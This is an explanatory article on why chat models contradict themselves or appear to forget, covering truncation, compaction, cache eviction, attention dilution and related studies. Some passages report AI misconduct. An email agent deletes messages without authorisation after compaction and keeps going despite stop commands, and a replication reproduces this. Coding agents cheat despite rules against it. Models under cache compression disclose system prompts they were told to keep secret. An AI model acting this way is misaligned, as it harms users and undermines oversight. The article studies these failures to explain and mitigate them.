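# Why language models contradict themselves and seem to forget, and how probing exposes it

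## What the two failures are and how a chat model reads a conversation

A chat model is a language model, a program that predicts text, set up to exchange messages with a person. Chat models sometimes contradict something they said earlier or ask for information the user has already given. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) described both failures in chatbots they had built at Facebook. In their example of apparent forgetfulness, a user tells the bot that they have a dog, and later in the same conversation the bot asks what pets they have.

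Roller and colleagues said that their bots contradicted themselves only occasionally, and that the larger versions did so less often. They attributed the question about pets to a failure of logic, though it looks like forgetting. The model does not infer "do not ask this user what pets they have" from "this user has a dog". They noted that this explanation applies only if the user's statement is still in the model's input. They also expected people who probed the bots to see more of both failures. Ordinary language rarely contains contradictions, so a model that imitates it will rarely produce them, but unusual responses from the user would probably expose them again.

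Roller and colleagues marked much of this as belief with the words "we believe". They did not report how often either failure occurred, and they ran no experiment to separate a missing logical link from other causes. The failures they printed came from a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the middle of three sizes. Only later evidence can show whether the claims also hold for the far larger models in use today. Weighing that evidence requires knowing what a chat model takes as input and what it does with that input.

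### From tokens to a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the tokens so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. After "My dog's name is", a model might give "Max" a probability of 4 per cent, "Bella" 3 per cent and "Thursday" almost nothing (the figures are made up). The software around the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred such rounds.

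Because of the random draw, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Roller and colleagues, however, mostly used beam search, which keeps several partial replies and extends the most likely ones, so the same input always produces the same reply.

Turning such a predictor into a chat partner takes little work. Shanahan and colleagues describe two steps: a program alternates the user's text with the model's continuations, and a preamble at the top sets the scene, much as a script introduces a character. Companies then usually train the model further on feedback from people or other models. At each turn, the model continues the transcript, which is the text of the conversation so far.

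Inside the model, every token starts as a list of numbers from a lookup table. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*,

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, which is a list of numbers. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a calculation on that token alone. The term $a_i^l$ is the output of attention, the operation by which the model weighs earlier tokens. Attention is the only operation that passes information from one token to another.

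Attention works by matching. For token $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, which acts roughly as a search term, and for each token $j$ up to that point a key $k_j$, which acts as a label. The better the match, the larger the weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The weights add up to one, so a token can gain weight only at the expense of others. The model uses them to form a weighted sum of a further list, the value, which carries the content each token has to offer. Real models run many of these calculations side by side in every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next one.

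Rai and colleagues use the word "dog" to illustrate what a hidden state can hold. A model that processes the token may extract features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". When the model is about to write a question some turns later, attention can carry "pet" forward from the user's sentence. That alone does not prevent the redundant question, since a mention of a dog makes pets a likelier topic and may even make "what pets do you have?" more likely. The question becomes improbable only if training has made it improbable after such a transcript. The equations include no step that compares a finished reply with what came before. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and a check can take place there, but the same process produces those tokens too.

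### What remains between turns

A standard chat model keeps no record of a conversation after it completes a reply. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide, and Anthropic tells developers to send the full history every time. When a user sends a tenth message, the application submits the nine earlier messages, the nine replies and the new message, and the model works from all of this text. Some services store the conversation on their own servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still receives the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills for it.

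The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take as input at once, and providers usually count the reply and any reasoning against the same limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of a million tokens for the company's newest models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The bots of 2020 could take in 128 tokens of history.

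The model's input also differs from what the user sees on the screen. Applications add instructions, documents and search results. Some products save notes about the user in one chat and insert them at the top of the next, which lets an assistant "remember" a preference from an earlier chat. With Anthropic's older models, the interface removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the input, but it keeps that reasoning for most of the newer ones. If an older model reaches a conclusion in its reasoning and leaves it out of the reply, the conclusion is missing from the input on the next turn.

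Telephone agents can also seem to forget because of transcription errors. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, points out that in one common design, other software transcribes the audio and the language model receives only the text. If that software garbles a booking code, the caller will think the agent has forgotten it, when the model never received the correct code.

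### Telling the failures apart

A self-contradiction is a pair of statements a model makes in one conversation that cannot both be true. For example, a model tells a user that a museum is closed on Mondays, then six messages later suggests going on Monday morning and says the museum will be open and quiet.

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar test, which checks whether the last utterance contradicts anything earlier in the dialogue. One bot in the paper's collection introduces itself as a stay-at-home mom. When the user asks how many kids it has, it replies that it has none yet but plans to get married soon. People can disagree about such cases, so Nie and colleagues kept a contradiction in their test data only if three additional annotators confirmed it.

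Subtler cases do not clearly fit the definition. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating flawed conversations to test automated judges, includes an instruction to contradict an earlier claim by changing a qualifier, so that "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". The change may mislead the user, but a cause can be both, so a tester who counts it as a self-contradiction is using a looser standard than "cannot both be true". An open correction is not a self-contradiction, because the model no longer stands by its earlier statement.

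Apparent forgetting is behaviour that looks as if the model had lost something the user told it, whatever the cause. For example, a user writes that she is flying from Lisbon, and a few messages later the model asks which city she is leaving from. Bogavelli and colleagues similarly score voice agents on observable behaviour. An automated judge assesses whether the agent avoids repetition and retains context across turns, but one cannot tell from a low score what went wrong inside the system.

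Loss of context and missing inference are two explanations for that behaviour. In a loss of context, the earlier statement is no longer in the model's input. For example, a novelist tells the model that her heroine is called Ines, then edits chapters with it for weeks, until the application drops the oldest messages to make room. The model then asks what the heroine is called, which is a sensible question given its remaining input.

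In a missing inference, the statement is in the input, but the model does not draw the conclusion that should change its reply. For example, a user mentions that she sold her car last week and then asks how to get three bags of soil home from the garden centre. The model advises her to line the boot with plastic. If she had asked whether she still owned a car, the model might well have answered correctly.

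Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built their *MultiChallenge* test partly from cases of this kind. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions in passing that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues deliberately left the allergy out of the final request, because a direct question about it would have tested only whether the model could find the fact.

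The paper treats the dog example as a missing inference. The exchange alone would look the same if the sentence about the dog had dropped out of the input, so the bracketed condition matters.

A self-contradiction also differs from a factual error. If the museum is open every day, a model that repeatedly says it closes on Mondays is wrong but consistent. When two statements of fact cannot both be true, at least one is false, but a tester can spot the contradiction without knowing which. The two kinds of error are not always easy to separate, because some contradictions are visible only to a reader who knows certain facts. Roller and colleagues print one example that, their caption explains, is a contradiction because Georgia is not in the Midwest.

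If a model tells one user that the museum closes on Mondays and tells another in a separate chat that it does not, one of them has received bad information, but neither conversation contains a contradiction. The model's input in the second chat included nothing from the first, and random sampling can be enough to produce the different answers.

Both failures have persisted since the bots of 2020. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also tested whether models stay coherent with their own earlier replies. In one conversation, the model has told a user to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user later says that the e-reader is connected and only choosing a book remains. Most of the models agreed, overlooking the registration step. When Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, ran newer models on a revised version of the test, the best score on using earlier information about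 the user was about 82 per cent, while coherence with the model's own replies remained "stubbornly difficult". These scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the test includes only conversations that at least three of six leading models had got wrong.

Five faults can produce these failures. The earlier statement may no longer be in the model's input, because the conversation outgrew the context window or the application replaced the older part with a summary. The statement may still be in the input but have too little influence on the reply. The model may be able to repeat the statement on request but fail to draw the conclusion its current reply needs. The model may never have settled on an answer, so it makes up a new one in each reply. Or it may mishandle an answer it has already given, keeping an early guess after the user has supplied better information,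 or dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects.

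## When earlier statements have left the model's input

The simplest way for a statement to leave the input is truncation. Once a conversation exceeds some limit, the software cuts the oldest text and sends the model only the rest. The bots of 2020 worked this way, and we can estimate roughly how soon a statement disappeared from the length of their replies.

Roller and colleagues report that their most engaging bot wrote 21.3 tokens per reply on average, and that the people talking to it wrote 16.3 per message. With a hard limit of 128 tokens of history, the bot could take in about

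$$\frac{128}{(21.3+16.3)/2} \approx 6.8$$

messages. The test conversations ran to at least 14, so by the end the bot was working from roughly the second half. Suppose a user says hello and then mentions her dog in her next message, the third of the conversation. When the bot writes message ten, the text from the dog onwards comes to about 129 tokens, so the sentence is right at the edge. By message twelve it has gone. The bot's input also included a persona, two sentences about the character it was to play. If those sentences counted towards the 128 tokens, the dog could drop out by message ten.

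These bots may therefore have forgotten some statements because the text was no longer in their input, a possibility that Roller and colleagues allowed for with a condition on their own explanation. They did not report how many messages separated the statement from the redundant question, so nobody can tell how often each explanation held. They also collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and found no significant drop in quality when evaluators compared the second halves with the shorter chats. But an evaluator who reads only the second half can't notice when the bot asks something the user already answered in the first half.

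Truncation is still in use. TanStack's *Compaction*, a guide to a toolkit for building chat applications, describes a default setting that drops the oldest messages once the transcript passes a limit. The stored transcript stays complete, so a user can scroll up and read messages that the model no longer receives.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older part of a transcript with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary on the company's servers, either when the application asks for one or when the input reaches a set number of tokens. The application can keep the last few turns word for word, but everything older reaches the model only through the summary. Anthropic suggests that developers write their own summarisation prompt if the default one loses something needed in a later turn. OpenAI returns the compacted material as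 an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can't open it to check whether an instruction was kept.

*RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software), includes a complete compaction prompt. It instructs the model to write a handoff summary that another agent could use to resume the task, covering progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data. The software then keeps the original task prompt, the new summary, and the agent's last action with its result. It deletes everything else, including the previous summary, so a detail that one summary omits will be missing from later ones unless it comes up again. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

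In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

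The explanation is Yue's own, and she had some doubts about it. In *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Windows Central quotes her as saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something. Her screenshot also shows the agent continuing after three messages telling it to stop. If those messages came after the compaction, as her account implies, the lost instruction explains only why the deletions began.

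Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox and not to act until told. At 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the transcript into a summary, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue without authorising any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among those 75.

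When Wang and colleagues repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, the number fell from 30 to 13. Because both versions used the same summary and inbox, the drop is strong evidence that the missing text caused many of the deletions. It doesn't explain the remaining 13, but the summary itself may have contributed. In one session, it described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which the user had never asked for.

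The same team then measured how often such conditions survive more broadly. They inserted 15 hand-written instructions into contexts of about 100,000 tokens and had several models summarise them. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of the instructions. The share reached about 90 per cent for some agent transcripts of 10,000 tokens and fell as the transcripts grew, although the summaries stayed about the same length. The team also used two-option questions to test whether models would still follow the instructions. After compaction, models chose the right option about 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

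These conditions were harsh. The instruction stood at the very start, and each ordinary chat in the test joined together an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summary might reasonably treat an early instruction as out of date, although this one began with "For the rest of this session". Losses were milder in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 such sessions, containing 269 instructions from users. The next summary dropped 19 per cent of these instructions according to one automated judge, and 24.5 per cent according to another.

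Summaries dropped 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a prohibition, though perhaps not correctly. An agent can also recover much of what it has built by reading its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

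Repeated compaction increased the loss of instructions. In another test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating while they rebuilt a program from scratch. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Losses varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. However, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have started it.

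As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy standing instructions to a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The list held more than 90 per cent of the instructions, and models then chose the right option at least 93 per cent of the time. This suggests that most of the loss comes from relying on a single summary for everything. A summary can also introduce errors, for instance by recording a guess as fact.

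### Deleted cache entries

A statement can also become unavailable to the model while the transcript is still complete. To generate each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the conversation and takes up a lot of memory, so some systems delete part of it, which is called eviction.

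After an eviction, the model computes attention weights only over the tokens whose entries remain. Those tokens receive the attention that the deleted ones would have had, and nothing in the calculation indicates that entries are missing.

Eviction methods differ in what they keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV keeps whatever the last few tokens of the current prompt attend to most, which works well if the prompt ends with the question. But in a conversation, a question that depends on an old fact may come twenty messages after the software has deleted that fact.

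*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tests this case. Its conversations run to 30 rounds but only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, with one fact near the start, one in the middle and a question about them at the end. With the full cache, the model recalled 92 per cent of the facts. When the software had to choose which fifth of the cache to keep before the question arrived, the model recalled none of the facts under the two methods that rank tokens by the current query. Under H2O it recalled 17 per cent, and none on a second set of conversations. To a user, this would look like forgetting in a chat far shorter than the context window.

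Eviction can also remove one instruction but leave another in place. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) gave two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, a system prompt, which is the set of instructions that an application places before a conversation. One instruction was not to disclose the prompt, and the other was a task, such as writing in a certain format. As the software deleted more of the prompt's cache, the models kept doing the task but began to disclose the instructions on request. At very high rates of deletion, they disclosed less again because they had lost the text to disclose.

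Chen and colleagues traced this to how the methods chose what to keep. Most kept far more of the task than of the ban on disclosure. Deleting the same fraction of each part reduced the problem but wasn't enough by itself. One method already deleted nearly equal fractions and still did badly because it kept the wrong tokens within each part. The experiment compressed only fixed prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens as a conversation grows.

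*KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, concludes that standard eviction does not suit conversations with many turns. It points to methods that keep every entry in memory and limit which ones the model uses in the current turn. This takes more memory than eviction, but a fact the model did not use in one reply is still available for the next.

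A deleted fact may also survive in the assistant's own words. If the assistant has replied "since you're vegetarian, try the lentils", that reply can still supply the fact after the user's original message is gone. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026), a study of chats about images, finds that the assistant's earlier text can stand in for deleted visual evidence, mainly when that text states the fact outright. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with compaction when some agents restated a constraint as they worked, which put it back into the transcript.

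### A state of fixed size

Some models never keep an entry for every token. State-space models, of which Mamba is a well-known example, carry a block of numbers of fixed size and update it as they read:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new token and $s_{t-1}$ is the state before it. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $B_t$ controls how the new token enters. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text becomes. All the tokens share the same space in the state, so later ones can blur or overwrite earlier ones.

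A counting argument shows why recall must have a limit. A state of $M$ bits can take at most $2^M$ different values. To repeat $n$ facts exactly, each with $V$ possibilities, the model needs a different state for each of the $V^n$ combinations, and so

$$n \le \frac{M}{\log_2 V}$$

A state of 10,000 bits could hold at most 1,000 facts with 1,024 possibilities each. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) bounds recall for fixed-state models in general. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that, for one recall task, any pure state-space model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to $W \log W$, where $W$ is the number of possible words.

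Models without attention have done worse at recall than their size would suggest. *Echo* (2026) cites an earlier test in which an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free model with 1.4 billion. It also cites a finding that making one layer in eight an attention layer restores abilities that pure state-space models lack. For this reason, many developers now build hybrids that combine the two kinds of layer. Qwen3.5, for example, has one attention layer for every three layers with a fixed-size state.

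*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests the two parts separately. The experimenters fed a hybrid some text and saved its attention cache and its fixed-size state, then had it answer a question with one intact and the other reset. Recall depended on the attention cache, and the model could not look things up in the fixed-size state. A hybrid whose cache has lost a booking code is therefore unlikely to recover it from the state.

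Researchers disagree about how much of this weakness comes from the design. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) finds that much of the gap can be removed by adding a component that takes little compute and using a training schedule that gradually increases the distance between fact and question. Two of the remaining difficulties are storing more facts than the state can hold and answering questions that the model could not predict when it updated the state. The second difficulty also causes cache eviction to fail.

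### Memory stores across chats

A memory store removes the need to guess what will matter later. The software saves notes or whole conversations outside the model. When a new message arrives, it searches them for passages that seem relevant and inserts a few into the input. If the search misses a passage, the model can't use it, even though it is still stored. Suppose a user mentions in March that she uses a wheelchair, and in June asks for a walking route through Prague. A search for text that resembles her request may return an old chat about Prague hotels and miss her message about the wheelchair.

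*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a test of such long-term memory. It contains 100 artificial conversations, each between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long, and 2,000 questions that human reviewers checked. A system has to recall details, put events in order, notice when the user has contradicted an earlier statement, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and decline to answer when the conversation doesn't contain the answer. Even models with context windows of a million tokens did substantially worse as the conversations got longer, with or without a search component.

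The wrong answers in these results have several causes. A 10-million-token conversation can't fit in a one-million-token window, so part of it must be missing from the input. Where the whole conversation did fit, a wrong answer can't be due to loss of context in the strict sense. Tavakoli and colleagues improved the scores by combining a searchable index of the full conversation, the most recent turns, and a running list of important facts. The average gain over the best alternative was between 3.5 and 12.7 per cent, depending on the model. Better storage and search therefore help, but much of the problem remains unsolved.

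### Why the answers stay confident

A model often has no sign that it has lost a statement. It assigns probabilities to the next token whatever its input contains, and the remaining text can make a certain kind of answer very likely without determining its content. *PACE* (2026) describes a coding agent whose cache SnapKV had reduced. The agent kept writing well-formed Python but invented names, because the remaining text was enough to show where a name belonged but not which one. It recalled 5 per cent of the facts from its session, and none of the class, field or constant names. Its code passed 2 of 75 checks.

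When the input contains nothing relevant to a question, a model tends to give its default answer, the one it gives most often without other information. Losing an earlier statement can therefore make the model contradict itself or seem to forget. If a bot says it lives in Leeds and that reply later drops out of its input, it may then say it lives in London. If the missing statement was the user's, the model may ask for it again or fill the gap without asking. For example, a user who said at the start that she cooks for five may get a recipe for four and not notice the error right away.

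## When earlier text is present but its influence fades

A statement can stay in the model's input and still affect the replies less and less as the conversation grows. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Attention weights add up to one, so each new token takes some weight from the others. If every token had the same score, meaning that its key matched the current query equally well, a statement of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ more would receive a share of

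$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

A 50-token statement would have half the weight after another 50 tokens, and about 1 per cent after 5,000. Researchers call this attention dilution.

Trained models give some tokens more attention than others. Suppose each token of the statement scores 5 points higher than each later token. Because weights grow exponentially with scores, each statement token gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of a later token. The statement then gets about 60 per cent of the total weight when 5,000 tokens follow it, but its share falls to 13 per cent after 50,000. A fixed advantage only delays dilution, so to keep the share constant, the advantage would have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

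The scores also depend on the current query, which reflects what the model is reading or writing at that moment. A sentence about a dog may get almost no weight while the model explains a tax form, but a lot when the user asks about pets.

### Heads that find earlier text

The attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer are called heads, and some specialise in finding and copying earlier text.

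*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two heads do this together. Suppose a transcript contains the name "Ines Marlow", and the model has just written "Ines" again. A head in an earlier layer has already copied some information about each token into the hidden state of the next one, so the hidden state of "Marlow" includes the information that "Ines" came before it. A second head, the induction head, matches the new "Ines" to that information, attends to "Marlow" and makes it more likely to be the next token.

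Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that other heads copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A model can therefore keep the meaning of an earlier sentence but lose its exact wording, which matters much more for a booking code than for a food preference.

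Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that find a fact in a long text. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in thousands of tokens of unrelated text and asks the model about it. For each token the model wrote in its answer, they checked whether a head attended most strongly to that same token in the hidden sentence. A head that did so for nine tokens of a ten-token answer scored 0.9. After about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads had an average score above 0.1, and they named these retrieval heads.

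Disabling the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50. Disabling the same number of other heads had much less effect. In one example, the hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some of the retrieval heads disabled, the model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. This second answer is fluent and plausible, much like the default answers models give when a statement is no longer in the input.

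The models sometimes failed even with no heads disabled. When they made up an answer, the retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token of the input, which many heads attend to without getting much information from it. When they answered with the wrong part of the text, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence. Disabling the retrieval heads also damaged written step-by-step reasoning, but barely affected answers the model gave directly from what it had learned in training. A model that checks its earlier replies in its reasoning therefore probably relies on the same few heads.

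A search for heads that copy text exactly can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) can find both kinds because it selects heads by how much attention they direct from a question to the input text. *DySCO* (2026) bases its method for generating text from long inputs on heads selected this way.

### How fast a prompt's influence fades

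Retrieval heads can overcome dilution when the current text calls for an earlier statement. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured what happens when the current text doesn't. The title refers to a physics result that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

Xiang took two differing prompts, such as "It was raining in Paris today" and "It was snowing in Paris today", and added the same human-written passage to both. Any difference between the model's hidden states at the same point in the passage therefore had to come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuations, the two texts would have diverged, and a difference in hidden states might only have reflected the different words.

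The difference that remained after $t$ tokens, averaged over several passages, shrank approximately as

$$t^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number for the speed of fading, not an attention weight. A value of 1 is the rate at which a fixed prompt loses its share of evenly spread attention, and a value of 0 would mean no fading. Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models of the same design. At $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as much text leaves

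$$10^{-0.6} \approx 0.25$$

or a quarter of the difference, and a hundred times as much leaves 6 per cent. At $\alpha = 0.3$, within the range for untrained models, ten times as much text leaves half.

Larger differences between prompts did not last proportionally longer. In the last layer of the trained model Pythia-160m, the effect of changing one word faded at a rate of 0.69, and the difference between two unrelated sentences faded at 0.70. The difference between a sentence and its paraphrase faded more slowly, at 0.59.

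Training makes a prompt's influence fade faster, which Xiang explains by distinguishing two routes through which a prompt can affect later tokens. A later token can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to tokens in between that already carry information from the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73 to 97 per cent of the late difference beyond the first layer, and it barely faded. Training weakened relay within about the first billion tokens of text.

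The content of the passage also mattered, but only in trained models. When Xiang shuffled the passage's sentences, the deeper layers of these models lost the prompt more slowly. Coherent text may give those layers more relevant recent material to attend to, which would displace the prompt, but Xiang did not test this explanation.

#### The theorem

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference between the two hidden states. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, the difference in the last layer after $t$ tokens is at most of the order

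$$O\!\left(\frac{P(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}\right)$$

The proof works layer by layer. In the models it covers, attention scores are bounded, so the prompt's share of attention is at most a constant times $P/t$. Each layer after the first can also relay information from the prompt, which multiplies the bound by at most one factor of $\log t$. The proof assumes that hidden states stay a minimum distance from zero wherever the model rescales them. Under these conditions, two prompts followed by the same text eventually give almost the same probabilities for the next token. The theorem is "conditional" because it compares the prompts with that text held fixed.

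The limit is informative only once $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token's query produces. In trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18 in the early layers and larger in the deep layers. For a prompt of $P = 50$ tokens and a gap of 17, $P e^{\Delta}$ is about 1.2 billion tokens. Xiang's passages ran to about 2,000 tokens, so the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts the measured rates.

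#### Restoring the prompt's share

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. For a later token at position $q$, the bonus was

$$s \log \frac{q+1}{P}$$

With evenly spread attention and a strength of $s = 1$, this almost exactly cancels the loss of share. As a control, Xiang gave an equally strong bonus to a stretch of the same length at the start of the passage. The cost appears as a rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The results for the last layer of trained Pythia-160m were:

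| Strength of bonus | Fading rate, bonus on prompt | Rise in perplexity | Fading rate, bonus on passage | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The bonus on the prompt slowed the fading far more than the control did, which is good evidence that dilution contributes to the fading. Tuning the bonus separately for each head stopped or reversed the fading, but raised perplexity by at least 140 per cent. This result is weaker evidence about how the original model works, because the change disrupted the model so much.

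The bonus also changed what chat models wrote. Xiang told a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to answer only in French and had it generate 2,048 tokens. At $s = 0.5$, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31 to 94 per cent. But in a similar test of a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half rose from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent.

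In other tests, Xiang let models continue prompts freely and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two prompts had produced the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, but it identified the prompt's language more than 80 per cent of the time. Each French word in the output makes the next more likely to be French, so the language persists. A similar difference is likely in a chat, where a request for short answers leaves a trace in every later reply, but a nut allergy may go unmentioned for fifty messages.

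Although the prompt's influence faded in these experiments, they do not show that the models would have failed a direct question about it. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the models behind the fading rates had no chat training. More importantly, the passages came from Wikipedia articles and contained no questions about the prompt. The weather in Paris rarely helps to predict the next word of an unrelated article, so a model that gives it less weight may be predicting well. If the passage had ended with "Was it raining or snowing?", the new query might have matched the old sentence strongly enough for the retrieval heads to find it.

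### Answers to direct questions

The best current models do very well when a question points to earlier text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes results on MRCR v2, a test in which a long conversation contains several very similar requests and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. With eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0 per cent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. These are each model's best results at any effort setting.

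If attention were spread evenly, a 500-token reply in a million-token conversation would get about 0.05% of the weight. The scores are therefore strong evidence that trained models can overcome this dilution over very long distances. They also make fading a poor explanation when such a model fails to repeat a plain fact from a short chat.

Models are less likely to answer correctly when nothing in the question resembles the text it depends on. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that leading models had become almost perfect at simple needle tests, and warns that this gives the false impression that long inputs no longer cause problems. It cites a 2024 benchmark in which accuracy fell sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was implicit. That result predates the newest models by two years, but the difference between explicit and implicit information still matters because the question in a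 needle test usually specifies what to look for.

A statement's position can matter as well as its distance. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models used facts from the start or end of a long input better than facts from the middle, a pattern they named "lost in the middle." Simple dilution doesn't predict this, because it treats all positions alike. Even recent text can be hard for models to use, and *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models struggle to locate the last few items in a list.

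Part of the effect may come from how models represent position. In the first layer of the smaller Qwen2.5 model, Xiang found that attention to the prompt fell with distance on average, but swung about 30 per cent above and below that trend. A statement could therefore regain some attention as the conversation grew longer. Testing a statement at several depths is a simple way to avoid mistaking the effect of one position for a general failure.

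### Standing instructions

A standing instruction has to affect later replies even when the user's new message doesn't refer to it. If a user asks for answers in French at the start of a chat and later asks about London, the new message contains nothing about French. Standing instructions are therefore more likely to fade than facts the user asks about directly.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be joyful. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a fixed question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. They left the rest of the conversation unchanged so they could compare how well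 the chatbot followed its instruction from round to round.

Both LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In a test across 200 conversations, LLaMA2 also began to follow the instruction given to the bot it was talking to, which it could only have picked up from that bot's messages. Recent text had begun to influence how the model wrote, weakening the effect of its own system prompt.

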